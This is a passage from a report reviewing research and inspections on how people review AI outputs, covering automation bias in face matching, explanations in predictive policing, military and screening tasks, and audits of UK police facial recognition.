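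Carragher and Hancock expected people to do better when the system's mistakes were obvious, so for one group they chose errors on pairs that at least 89% of people had solved unaided. Participants would have beaten the system by correcting those errors and accepting everything else, but they finished almost eight points below it. Their accuracy on the easy pairs fell when they saw the system's wrong answer. This counts against the usual argument for human review, that a person will notice the absurd mistakes even if the subtle ones get through.

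Participants' accuracy barely changed when they saw answers from the poor system, which was right only slightly more often than chance. This was true even when the researchers had said only that its answers would be right on "most" pairs. Participants could evidently judge roughly how good a system was over many faces, but they were much worse at judging whether it was right about a particular face.

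Automation bias therefore explains only part of the result. If people had simply followed the good systems, they would have scored higher.

### What trust does to error correction

In the 2024 trust study, Carragher and colleagues had 160 people in the United States judge 40 pairs of faces alone and 40 with a system that was 95% accurate. Average accuracy was 82.2% alone and 91.3% with the system. Beforehand, 130 participants said they trusted the system to help and 30 said they did not. Those who trusted it improved by a median of 10 percentage points, compared with 6.25 for the others.

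But the people who trusted the system were worse at correcting its errors, which is supposedly why organisations keep a human reviewer. Everyone saw it make two errors. The trusting group corrected 1.06 of them on average and the distrustful group 1.33. Both groups had solved about 1.55 of two equivalent pairs without a wrong answer on the screen. The researchers had not planned this comparison, and two errors per person is not many, so the size of the difference is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that reviewers trained to be more sceptical would catch more false matches but also reject more true ones.

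Overall accuracy can also hide large differences in how people review. Thirty-seven participants scored exactly 95%, the same as the system. Eight of them accepted every answer it gave, while another eight corrected both of its errors but overruled two correct answers. A manager could not tell from the scores who had done no reviewing and who had found every mistake.

Fifteen participants got everything right with the system's help. High scorers tended to be already good at matching faces and to trust the technology, so Carragher and colleagues suggest selecting reviewers for both qualities. Some of the fifteen were probably lucky, since they judged only 40 pairs. The three people who had scored 100% without help all made at least one mistake with it. Selecting reviewers would require a proper test, because participants' confidence in their own ability was not reliably related to how well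 they did.

### Rare mismatches and similarity scores

In most of these experiments, half of the pairs were mismatches, whereas at a border almost everyone carries their own passport. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) made only 16 of 160 pairs mismatches and chose faces to reflect the ethnic mix of London, where the participants lived. They did not alter the algorithm's answers, which were all correct, and they told participants that the algorithm had been over 99.9% accurate in earlier tests.

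Participants judged each pair of faces first without help and then with the algorithm's output. One group of 54 saw a similarity score, rescaled so that anything above 0.5 meant a match. Another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups' accuracy improved by a similar amount, but nobody reached the 100% they could have achieved by copying the algorithm.

The groups differed in the kind of mistake they made. Within the first 40 pairs, people who saw only the verdict became more inclined to answer "match" and so more likely to accept an impostor. Their confidence also increased about as much for borderline pairs as for clear ones. People who saw the scores changed their minds less when a score was close to 0.5. The score was not a probability, but it helped them see which of the system's answers were close calls.

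Carragher and Hancock had found no benefit from adding scores to a verdict. Their participants could answer only "same" or "different", while Mueller's had six levels of confidence, which makes small changes easier to detect. The rarity of mismatches may also matter, since a long run of matches gives people a reason to expect another. On this evidence, showing scores can reduce the bias towards accepting matches but does not make people better at telling faces apart. Other experiments have tested whether a fuller explanation would do more.

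The two studies' findings on trust also differ somewhat. Mueller's participants completed a general questionnaire on attitudes to AI, and their scores did not predict how much they improved. Carragher and colleagues asked about trust in the particular system that people were about to use, which may be the more useful question for an employer.

### Two, five or ten seconds

The most recent of these experiments on displayed answers, *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025), adds time pressure. The researchers recruited 129 people in the United States and showed each of them 78 pairs of faces. A third of the pairs stayed on the screen for two seconds, a third for five and a third for ten. People without a time limit usually answer in five or six seconds, so only the two-second condition was really rushed.

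After the faces disappeared, participants gave a first answer on a six-point scale. They then saw a simulated system's decision and gave a final answer. The system was right on 72 of the 78 pairs, or 92.3%, and participants knew this figure. Its six errors were one wrong "same" and one wrong "different" at each speed.

The system's advice improved people's accuracy at all three speeds, most when they had the least time. With advice, people were still less accurate on average than the system alone. When the system was wrong, people's final answers were less accurate than their first ones, whether they had seen the faces for two seconds or ten.

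The larger improvement under time pressure comes from the machine. A hurried operator makes fewer mistakes with a good system than alone, but someone who has had only two seconds to look has less evidence of their own with which to challenge the system. If the organisation wants the operator to find the system's errors, a rise in average accuracy is the wrong measure of success.

Giving reviewers ten seconds did not solve the problem either, as extra time does not stop a displayed answer from influencing them. More time should still improve their own judgement, since earlier work cited by Hua and colleagues found that even professional examiners did worse with two seconds than with thirty.

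Participants gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, which is roughly what *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends. They still abandoned some correct answers when the machine disagreed. Recording a first judgement does not protect the final one if the same person can revise it afterwards, but a police force that kept both answers could count how often its operators change a correct "different" to a wrong "same".

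The influence of time pressure may depend on how difficult the faces are. An earlier version of the study, with easier faces, produced the same pattern but no statistically significant effect despite a large sample. The researchers suspected that people had done too well unaided to leave much room for improvement, so they switched to harder pairs. Each person also saw only two wrong answers at each speed, which is little data for measuring error correction. The photographs had gone by the time the advice appeared, so participants were comparing it with a memory, whereas an operator at a desk can look again.

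### Combining independent judgements

The evidence that people improve accuracy is stronger when they don't see the machine's answer. Carragher and Hancock cite a 2018 study by Phillips and colleagues, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and partner universities, which compared forensic examiners, other skilled people and algorithms. Examiners rated pairs of faces without seeing the algorithm's output, and the researchers then combined the two sets of judgements mathematically. An examiner's rating combined with a good algorithm's was more accurate than either alone.

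This differs from checking a displayed answer because the person's judgement stays separate from the system's. Suppose an operator thinks two photographs probably show different people, sees that the system has called them a match and changes the answer to "same". The file now contains two judgements in favour of a match, but the operator's is partly copied from the system's. If the operator had answered without seeing the system's verdict, the file would show a disagreement. A formula could then give the pair a middling score, or a supervisor could send it to a second examiner.

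Signal detection theory, the source of the *d′* measure, gives an idea of how much accuracy is available. If a person and a system make independent errors, and a formula gives each source the right weight, their combined sensitivity is

*d′* combined = √(*d′* person² + *d′* system²).

In one of Carragher and Hancock's experiments, participants had an average *d′* of 1.70 unaided and the system had 2.93. The formula gives 3.39 for the two combined, or about 95% correct answers with no bias towards "same" or "different". Even a much weaker judge can improve on a good system's results if the two make different errors. The system alone scored 92.9%, and people who saw its answers scored 84.0%.

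The gain would be smaller in practice because people's errors and the algorithm's are not fully independent. Carragher and Hancock found a correlation of 0.56 between people's accuracy on matching pairs and the algorithm's similarity scores, so people tended to struggle with the same true matches that the algorithm scored lower. The relationship was weaker for mismatched pairs. The calculation also needs graded judgements from both the person and the algorithm, so a system that reports only "same" or "different" leaves out information that could improve the result.

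Barragan and colleagues raise a more serious doubt about applying the 2018 result to security work. The result did not separate false matches from missed ones, and they suspect that people helped mostly by recognising true matches that the algorithm had missed. A person can still see a resemblance that a poor photograph or an injury hides from software, but has no such advantage when two different people look alike. If they are right, combining human and algorithmic judgements would help police find more suspects but do less to protect strangers who resemble those suspects.

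Combining two ratings with a formula also changes who decides, because the operator only supplies evidence and the formula produces the result. Carragher and Hancock say the operator would still need a way to report a glaring error. An agency could give the final decision to somebody else, but if that person sees the combined score first, they too will be judging with an answer already in front of them.

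### Differences from police work

Most of the participants were students or members of the public taking part for course credit or a small payment. They had little reason to care whether they accepted the wrong face, and Mueller and colleagues think that officials who understand the consequences might be less biased towards a match. This is not enough reason to dismiss the results, because the passport officers used the software every day and did no better than untrained people. Job experience alone is apparently not enough to make people better at the task. The seven specialist examiners did do better, but none of the experiments on displayed answers tested examiners of that standard.

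Because the errors were artificial, the experiments may overestimate how many real errors a reviewer would catch. Howard and Barragan attached random labels to the faces, while Carragher, Hancock and Hua reversed answers that a real algorithm had got right. Barragan and colleagues point out that none of their pairs would have fooled a modern commercial system. Developers often test such systems at settings that allow one false match in a million comparisons, and the remaining false matches are likely to involve people with very similar faces.

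Most of these tasks also used single pairs, whereas a police search returns a list. A simulated police search from 2025 came closer by showing 149 participants three candidates for each probe image, with randomly assigned confidence scores or biographical details. Random scores let researchers separate the effect of the score from the effect of the resemblance. On a real list, candidates who look more like the probe image usually score higher, so if operators mostly choose the top-ranked candidate, their police force cannot tell from that alone whether they compared the faces or followed the ranking.

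Participants in the face-matching tasks could not look for corroborating evidence, so the rates at which they accepted wrong faces are not rates of wrongful arrest. The rates reflect police work most closely when an investigator accepts the operator's match without looking for other evidence.

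## Experiments on explanations and on other security tasks

People in the face-matching experiments saw a verdict or a score, but never a reason for it. A reason should help reviewers by giving them something to check, but it could also make a wrong answer more convincing.

Suppose police software recommends that a patrol car wait beside a motorway, with the explanation that robbers often escape by fast roads. The officer can use that explanation to judge whether the recommendation is wrong. A driver the officer stops may want it as a justification. A year later, an auditor may need to reconstruct what the software recommended and from what data. An explanation that satisfies the driver may not help the officer find a mistake, and it may be useless to the auditor.

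### Advice that officers already agreed with

*Just like I thought* (Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, 2023) tested 124 Dutch police officers with a mock system based on one that the Dutch police were developing. Officers read about a burglary, a cash machine robbery and a stabbing. For each crime, they saw a map with two places where they could intercept the suspects, and the system recommended one place.

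The researchers knew from interviews which place officers would favour. After a cash machine robbery, for example, officers expect the suspects to drive to a motorway. The system recommended the motorway to a randomly chosen group of participants and another place to the rest. Some officers also received a one-sentence reason, either that robbers often escape by the motorway or that a car at the other place would stop the suspects from reaching the neighbouring town.

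Officers trusted the advice more when it matched professional judgement, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Explaining the advice made no statistically significant difference to trust, although officers noticed the reasons and rated the explained advice as more detailed. Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it, and the odds were about a quarter higher for each extra point of trust.

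Agreement therefore seems to have mattered more than explanation, but the estimate for explanations is imprecise, and the data don't rule out an effect as large as that of agreement. The main analysis also linked officers' choices to their trust and did not directly compare how often they followed advice with and without an explanation.

Neither place on the map was the right answer, so the experiment could not show whether explanations help people find errors. It also could not separate following advice from agreeing with it, since an officer who went to the motorway might have gone there anyway. A group that received no advice could have shown how many officers would choose the motorway on their own, but the researchers left it out because including it would not have tested any of their hypotheses.

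Selten and colleagues conclude that officers who trust their own judgement can reject a bad recommendation that contradicts it, but will probably accept a mistake they would have made themselves. Officers may also reject good advice from a system whose developers have corrected it for bias, because it differs from what they are used to. If a police force buys such a system to change where officers look, human review could restore the old pattern.

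### Explanations when half the advice is wrong

Trust is a poor measure of how well someone reviews AI outputs, because a reviewer should trust some and reject others. *Explainable AI Is No Silver Bullet* (Bruijnes, Grimmelikhuijsen and Robeer, 2025) describes appropriate reliance as neither stubbornly rejecting AI recommendations nor complacently accepting them.

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, came closer to testing this. They asked 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 members of the public to decide where to send a patrol. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes, chose a crime hotspot, saw the system's choice and then made a final decision. The system was wrong in four of the rounds.

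Some participants saw only the system's choice, while others also saw an explanation in text, graphics or both. The explanation gave a confidence percentage, the main factors with their weights, and a similar past case. No format made people better at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. On average, the public chose correctly in three rounds and the retired officers in four, the same score they would have got by copying the system every time.

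Retired officers who saw text and graphics together reported more trust than the others (61 against 41, on a scale from −100 to 100) but made no better decisions. The difference in trust is weak evidence because only 12 officers were divided among four displays. Members of the public rated explanations with graphics as more useful than no explanation, but these did not improve their decisions either. A police force that only asked its staff whether they found the explanations useful could easily conclude, wrongly, that the explanations improved decisions. Twelve members of the public said that when an explanation was hard to follow, they accepted the system's answer.

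The experiment has a weakness that is hard to avoid in predictive policing. Nobody can prove which hotspot was the right choice, so the researchers decided in advance which answers would count as correct. An explanation can expose an error only if it contains some sign of it, and the explanations for wrong recommendations did not necessarily contain one.

The paper's title comes from a participant who objected to the whole system. Predictive systems learn from recorded crime, and police tend to record more crime where they patrol more. Mehrotra and colleagues cite research by Ensign and colleagues on how this can send patrols back to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the actual crime rate. An explanation that names historical crime data as the main factor could be accurate and sound sensible to an officer, even though the problem comes from those data.

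### Reasons that a reviewer can check

Explanations have had mixed results in experiments outside policing. Selten and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Ribeiro and colleagues in which explanations helped people spot an algorithm's mistakes, and a 2021 study by van der Waa and colleagues in which explanations persuaded people to follow wrong advice. Mehrotra and colleagues cite one experiment in which visual explanations improved people's use of a system's recommendations and another in which lists of influential factors did not.

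A 2025 review by Romeo and Conti found that the most effective designs encourage people to think critically about the output and verify it independently, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026). Explanations that are simplistic or mentally demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

The results may be mixed because reviewers can check some explanations, such as a marked region on an X-ray, much more easily than others, such as the share of a face-match score that came from the eyes.

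Reviewers may also want global explanations, which describe how the system works in general. Selten and colleagues distinguish these from local explanations, which give the reasons for one output. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks for 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to learn the system's strengths and weaknesses and use that knowledge to look for errors. Similarly, an operator who knows that a face search performs badly on images taken from above can spend more time on those images. The researchers asked participants what they wanted but did not test whether it made them more accurate.

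### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

If explanations fail because people read them too passively, a system could ask for the reviewer's own answer first. Psychologists call features that interrupt quick acceptance *cognitive forcing functions*. Mehrotra and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which combining explanations with these functions helped people calibrate their trust in the system. The research also suggested that people often do not think much about explanations on their own.

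People who decide before seeing a system's recommendation may become attached to their answer. Half of the retired Dutch officers wrote that they had followed their own reasoning before looking at the recommendation. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that officers used the system to confirm their judgement. This reduces the risk of automation bias but makes it harder for a good system to correct a bad first guess. Every participant in that experiment decided first, so it cannot show what difference the order made.

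An organisation could show the explanation only when the reviewer and the system disagree. Reviewers would save time and read the explanation when they had most reason to question it. But nobody would examine the cases where the reviewer and the system made the same mistake, and Selten and colleagues' results suggest that reviewers are least likely to catch these errors.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

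The largest of these experiments tested advice without explanations. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and the UK. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. In most rounds, they then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

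After AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers about 20% of the time. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their competence. If they are right, a short introductory course could make reviewers rely on AI more. However, they compared different people at one point in time and did not train anyone. Their statistical models also explained only about 2% of the variation in who changed their answers.

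Changing an answer is not always automation bias, since the advice was often right. Participants also did little better than chance at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five untimed practice rounds, when guessing would have produced 2.5. Some were told that the AI had undergone "extensive testing and training", and it is reasonable for someone who is nearly guessing to take advice from such a system. People who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

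### Future officers compared with the public

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university.

The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which participants could identify the aircraft from the visible features. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. These are percentages of all the easier rounds, including those in which the advice was right. The researchers estimated that when the advice was wrong, cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores and other differences.

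Cadets also paid more attention than the public did to how well tested the source of advice was. They changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the system or analyst as extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6% when testing was still under way. For the public, the figures were 11.7% and 11.4%. Cadets seem to have used general information about reliability, and earlier experiments suggest that doing so is easier than recognising a particular wrong answer.

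Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the cadets' results, but they acknowledge they cannot prove it. The cadets got 77% of practice answers right, compared with 52% for the public. They also took part three years later, when more people had used AI tools. The adjustment for practice scores makes skill a less likely explanation but does not show which part of the cadets' training or experience mattered.

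The paper also reports that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%. These figures are probably too high. The analysis covers 1,592 public rounds and 516 cadet rounds, close to the totals for all easier rounds with AI advice (about 1,580 and 519), so it seems to include rounds in which the advice matched the participant's first answer. Participants who were already right and kept their answer after receiving correct advice may have been counted as rejecting it. If so, the experiment is much better evidence that cadets resisted wrong advice than that they ignored correct advice.

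### Baggage screening and missing alerts

In the aircraft task, the system always gave an answer when participants received AI advice. Airport screeners face another risk, because software that marks suspicious parts of an X-ray can leave a dangerous item unmarked. Kahn and colleagues call following a wrong recommendation an error of commission, and failing to act because the system raised no alert an error of omission. Their experiment measured only errors of commission.

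An invented example shows why omission matters. Suppose screeners working alone find 80 of every 100 prohibited items. With software, they find 95% of the items it marks but only 40% of those it leaves unmarked, because they have come to treat an unmarked bag as safe. If the software marks 90 of the 100 items, screeners find about 90, more than they find alone. If smugglers switch to items the software recognises less well and it marks only 60, screeners find 73, fewer than they find alone. At these rates, the software helps only if it marks at least 73% of prohibited items.

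A highlighted region does not help the screener find an item outside it, and may draw attention away from that item. An airport would therefore need to measure how often screeners find unmarked items as well as how well they handle alerts.

Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Results from a new system's first few weeks at an airport may therefore not show how screeners will behave after they have seen it work well for a year.

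### What intelligence analysts need to know about confidence

An intelligence analyst often has to pass an AI system's output to a minister or military commander who never sees the underlying material, so the analyst needs to understand the system's confidence and communicate it. In *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) studied this problem for the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security at the Alan Turing Institute. The UK's Joint Intelligence Organisation and GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency, commissioned the work.

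According to a summary by techUK (2024), a technology trade association, decision-makers were more willing to trust AI-enriched intelligence when non-AI sources supported it. Their technical knowledge varied greatly, and participants repeatedly said that decision-makers needed a basic understanding of AI before relying on such intelligence for important decisions. The report recommended guidance on communicating uncertainty, including standard terms for AI's limitations.

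Standard terms would help because a percentage can mean several things. Suppose a model labels 1,000 satellite images as missile sites, each with 90% confidence. The model is well calibrated if about 900 of the labels are correct. An analyst can rely on the 90% figure only if the new images resemble those used to test the model. In a different landscape or season, perhaps only 600 labels would be correct while the screen still showed 90%. The analyst therefore also needs to know how the model performed on similar images.

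A second model trained on the same satellite images would not be an independent check, because it may repeat the first model's mistake. Two outputs at 90% confidence could then make a decision-maker far too sure.

There is little evidence on what analysts do with these figures. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, says in a research proposal that it is unclear how analysts engage with uncertainty information from foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many AI tools, or how much this affects their reliance on a system. Intelligence agencies also disclose little about how they use AI, so Blanchard and Taddeo had to base their review on public information.

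### Explanations for the person affected and the auditor

Someone affected by a police decision may want an explanation to understand or challenge it, whether or not they have a legal right to one. Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*, tested explanations with members of the public using digital police services in two experiments, one of which had 1,005 participants. Explanations of any kind increased trust, and the researchers suggest that people may respond to the government's effort to explain, whatever kind of explanation it gives.

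This is encouraging for a police force that wants the public to use its services, but if almost any explanation increases trust, a poor one may reassure somebody who has good grounds to complain. Explaining a recommendation from a digital service is also easier than explaining an arrest. A better test of justification would measure whether people could identify a mistake in the decision and knew how to contest it.

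In the HSToday opinion column *Why Explainable AI Is Not Enough for Homeland Security Operations*, Mark Bailey argues that reviewers must be able to replay a warning and challenge the evidence behind it, not just receive a convincing reason for it. They would need to know which data changed and when, which sources contributed, and whether the same inputs would produce the same result. Bailey founded a company in this field, so he has a commercial interest, but the requirement is sensible.

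For a facial search, the record would include the probe image, the software version, the match threshold and the full candidate list. Without the version number, an auditor who repeated the search after an update might get different candidates and not know why. The record should also contain the operator's first and final answers, because the software's explanation cannot show why a person accepted the result.

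| Purpose of the explanation | What a good test would measure | What these experiments tested |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a wrong output | Whether people reject wrong outputs and keep right ones | Mehrotra and colleagues tested this and found no benefit; Selten and colleagues measured trust and agreement |
| Justifying a decision | Whether the person affected can understand and contest it | Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues measured trust |
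| Reconstructing a decision | Whether an auditor can reproduce the output and trace the decision | None tested this |

### Using a simpler model instead

Many explanations come from a separate method that estimates why a complex model produced its output, and the estimate can be wrong. If it matched the complex model in every case, the organisation could use the simpler estimate instead. Some researchers therefore prefer an interpretable model, one simple enough for people to follow its actual calculation.

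For example, a cyber alert system could give three points for a login from a new country, two for a new device and one for an unusual hour, and raise an alert at five points. An analyst who learns that the employee is on a business trip can remove the three points and see that the score no longer meets the threshold. An auditor can repeat the sum later. The analyst can also question the rule itself, perhaps because it treats every foreign trip as suspicious.

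A simpler model can produce better results if its reasons help analysts judge alerts, even if it is less accurate, which is the main objection to using one. Suppose a complex model flags 950 of 1,000 intrusions and a simple one flags 900, each with 4,000 false alerts. Analysts using the complex model keep 90% of the true alerts and reject half of the false ones, which leaves 855 true and 2,000 false alerts. If the simple model's reasons help analysts keep 95% of the true alerts and reject 80% of the false ones, they are left with the same 855 true alerts but only 800 false ones.

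However, if analysts review both models' alerts equally well, they end up with 810 true alerts from the simple model, 45 fewer than from the complex one. The case for the simple model depends partly on whether people use the reasons they can see. In Selten and colleagues' experiment, officers received reasons that anyone could understand, but the reasons had no clear effect on their trust.

The likely loss of accuracy also depends on the task. A points system can use facts that analysts already understand, such as a login's time and location. Face recognition starts with pixels, and a short list of readable measurements is unlikely to distinguish millions of faces as well as a complex model does. For cyber alerts, an organisation could compare the two models by giving two groups of analysts the same past cases, with a different model for each group, and counting the intrusions they miss and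 the false alerts they accept.

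## Inspections and audits of police facial recognition

Police rarely know for certain whether two faces match, as researchers do in an experiment, so evidence about how officers review possible matches in practice comes from people who watch them work or examine their records afterwards. Police use of facial recognition is best documented in England and Wales, where academic observers, a police inspectorate and a data protection regulator have studied it.

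### Forty-two alerts in London

Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray, then both at the University of Essex, attended six of the Metropolitan Police's early trials of live facial recognition. Their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology* (2019) records what happened after 42 alerts. Operators rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26. Officers lost four of those 26 people in the crowd and stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that the system had matched eight of them correctly and 14 incorrectly.

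The operators rejected 38% of the alerts, so they were clearly not approving everything, but most of the people whom officers stopped after human review were the wrong people. If we exclude the four people who disappeared and assume that all 16 rejected alerts were false, which nobody could confirm, review cut the number of wrong alerts from 30 to 14 and kept all eight correct ones. That roughly doubled the odds that an alert was correct. If any of the 16 was a wanted person, review improved the odds by less.

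Fussey and Murray also describe a "presumption to intervene" among officers. Some watchlist entries were out of date, so police stopped some people whose cases the courts had already dealt with. An operator could match such a person's face correctly and still send officers to make a pointless stop.

Twenty-two stops is such a small sample that, allowing for chance, the share of correct stops under those conditions could have been anywhere from about a fifth to three-fifths. The Minderoo Centre for Technology and Democracy's *A Sociotechnical Audit* (2022) criticised the Metropolitan Police for publishing neither an evaluation of racial and gender bias before the trials nor demographic data on the arrests that followed. Without those data, outsiders could not easily tell whether the technology was perpetuating racial profiling.

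### What the newer live figures leave out

By March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used live facial recognition, according to POST. The Metropolitan Police counted 2,067 true alerts out of 2,077 in 2024–25, a far higher share than Fussey and Murray's eight out of 42. Much of the improvement is probably real. The software is newer, and since July 2024 the force has used a threshold of 0.64, the value the National Physical Laboratory recommends. It had previously gone as low as 0.6. But Fussey and Murray watched the alerts themselves, whereas the later figures come from the police. In Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, Brian Plastow, accuses forces in England and Wales of "marking their own homework".

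The count covers the software's alerts before officers judge them, so it does not test human review. Officers might have rejected all ten false alerts or stopped all ten people. The count also excludes wanted people who walked past without setting off an alert. If the cameras recognised 89% of the wanted people who passed, as in the laboratory's tests, they missed about 255.

A true alert means that the person was on the watchlist, not that the stop was justified. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* reports 962 arrests from the Metropolitan Police's live deployments between September 2024 and September 2025, fewer than half the number of true alerts. The courts wanted 549 of the people arrested, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. Some of the other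 true alerts may have led to legitimate checks that ended without an arrest, and others may have involved the kind of outdated entry that Fussey and Murray saw, but the total does not distinguish between them.

Ten false alerts are also too few to compare ethnic groups usefully. If two groups of equal size faced the same risk, chance alone would split ten false alerts seven to three, or more unevenly, about a third of the time.

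Essex Police had an even lower error rate, one false match in 383,000 scans, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations*. Error rates per scan nearly always look tiny because almost nobody in a crowd is on the watchlist. The force still commissioned two independent studies of bias, which reached different conclusions, and paused its live deployments while it worked on the software and its procedures. *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), confirms that Essex Police paused after identifying potential accuracy and bias risks, shortly before the ICO was due to audit the force.

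### The inspection of retrospective searches

UK police request more than 300,000 retrospective facial recognition searches a year, though live cameras attract more public controversy. In November 2025 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, commissioned an inspection of how police use these searches. By then the government knew that the national search tool was biased. It also asked the inspectors to examine whether the bias had affected anyone, as a ministerial statement in Parallel Parliament's *Police* shows.

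In March and April 2026, HMICFRS inspectors visited the National Crime Agency and seven police forces, including the Metropolitan Police and British Transport Police. HMICFRS published the results in November 2026 as *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition*, which also draws on national audit figures and data about public attitudes. Visits to seven forces can show that a problem exists, but they are weaker evidence of how common it is nationally.

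The Home Office factsheet describes two human checks, one by the operator and one by the investigator. Inspectors found weaknesses mainly in the investigator's check. Experienced investigators generally understood the technology's limits, but some of their colleagues did not know that a match was intelligence rather than evidence. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* quotes the inspectors on a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action".

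Biometric Update reports that most of the existing guidance and training is for operators, and that less experienced investigators are more likely to request searches. The officers who most often receive matches, and who are responsible for corroborating them, are therefore among those least prepared to question them.

Skipping corroboration can let many more wrong candidates through. Suppose operators accept 30% of the wrong candidates they see, and investigators who look for other evidence catch 90% of those mistakes. Then 3% of the wrong candidates get through both checks. If one investigator in five looks for no other evidence and accepts whatever the operator sends, the figure rises to 8.4%, even though the written procedure is the same.

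An operator may also be more willing to pass on a doubtful match if they believe the investigator will check it, while the investigator assumes that a trained specialist has already settled the question. Each would then be relying on a check that the other had not made. HMICFRS did not measure how often this happens, but an investigator who mistakes a match for evidence is already treating the question as settled.

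Poor probe images reduce the value of both checks. Police had uploaded blurred photographs and frames containing several faces, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, which relays the Guardian's account of the inspection. A blurred image gives the software less detail to match and the operator less detail for catching its errors. The campaign group Liberty says in *Facial Recognition* that some forces have even searched with photofits, which are composites made from a witness's description. An operator who compares a photofit with a custody photograph, however carefully, can only show that someone resembles what the witness remembered.

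The inspectors called facial recognition searches a valuable and proportionate investigative tool when police use them appropriately, and noted that the searches had reduced the need to publish suspects' pictures in media appeals. A previous HMICFRS report had urged forces to use the technology more. But the 2026 inspection found that forces generally could not show that it had improved their performance, and often lacked the information to find out. By comparison, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner was able to count 81 positive matches from 4,006 searches of two databases, a rate of about 2%.

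The tool can still be useful at that rate, since a search takes seconds and one match may solve a serious crime. But an English force that does not record the results of its searches cannot tell its operators how rarely a search produces a lead.

### Who audits the searches

National rules require each force to audit 1% of its retrospective search records. The inspectors cited figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council on how the forces of England and Wales had done:

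| Audit result | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the correct number of records | 2 |
| Audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor who could not access the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

Some accounts of the inspection cite only two forces, which is a little unfair to the police because another ten did more than they had to. The other 31 of the 43 forces could not show that they had met the requirement. An auditor without access to the database is a clear example of nominal oversight, because the auditor cannot do the work.

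Even full compliance would reveal little about small forces. For a force that makes 1,000 searches a year, a 1% sample is ten records. If investigators acted improperly after one search in 100, ten records chosen at random would have only about a 10% chance of including such a case. For a force with 25,000 searches, the sample would be 250 records and the chance about 92%. A fixed percentage therefore gives the smallest forces the weakest check, and a minimum number of records would work better for them.

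An auditor can also examine only what officers have written down. Big Brother Watch, a critic of facial recognition, reads the inspection as showing that forces were not recording how they used the technology, so someone could become a suspect without a documented reason. If the record contains the match but not the operator's grounds for accepting it, the auditor can confirm that an operator was involved but not that the operator reviewed the match.

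### A biased search tool and a change of threshold

The search tool on the Police National Database uses an algorithm from Cognitec. The Home Office and the police commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test it, and the laboratory found that error rates differed between ethnic groups. It measured the false positive identification rate, among others, which is the share of searches for somebody *not* in the database that still return a face above the threshold. At a lower setting, this rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The AI Incident Database reproduces the white figure from a news report.

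In 10,000 such searches for each group, about four white, 400 Asian and 550 Black subjects would produce a possible match with a stranger. Results also differed by sex and age, and one concern was that women, and people in their twenties, were more likely than others to appear in them.

Ministers first learned of the bias in October 2024. In November the National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables that police had raised the threshold, then lowered it again within the month. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* describes the police feedback behind this reversal as lobbying.

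The Council's lead for the database told DESIblitz that the Council had not taken the decision lightly and had made it to protect the public from people who could cause harm. There is a trade-off, because a missed match can leave a violent offender unidentified. Fussey, who had also independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of the technology, told Liberty Investigates that convenience was a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights. He also pointed out that wrong matches waste police time.

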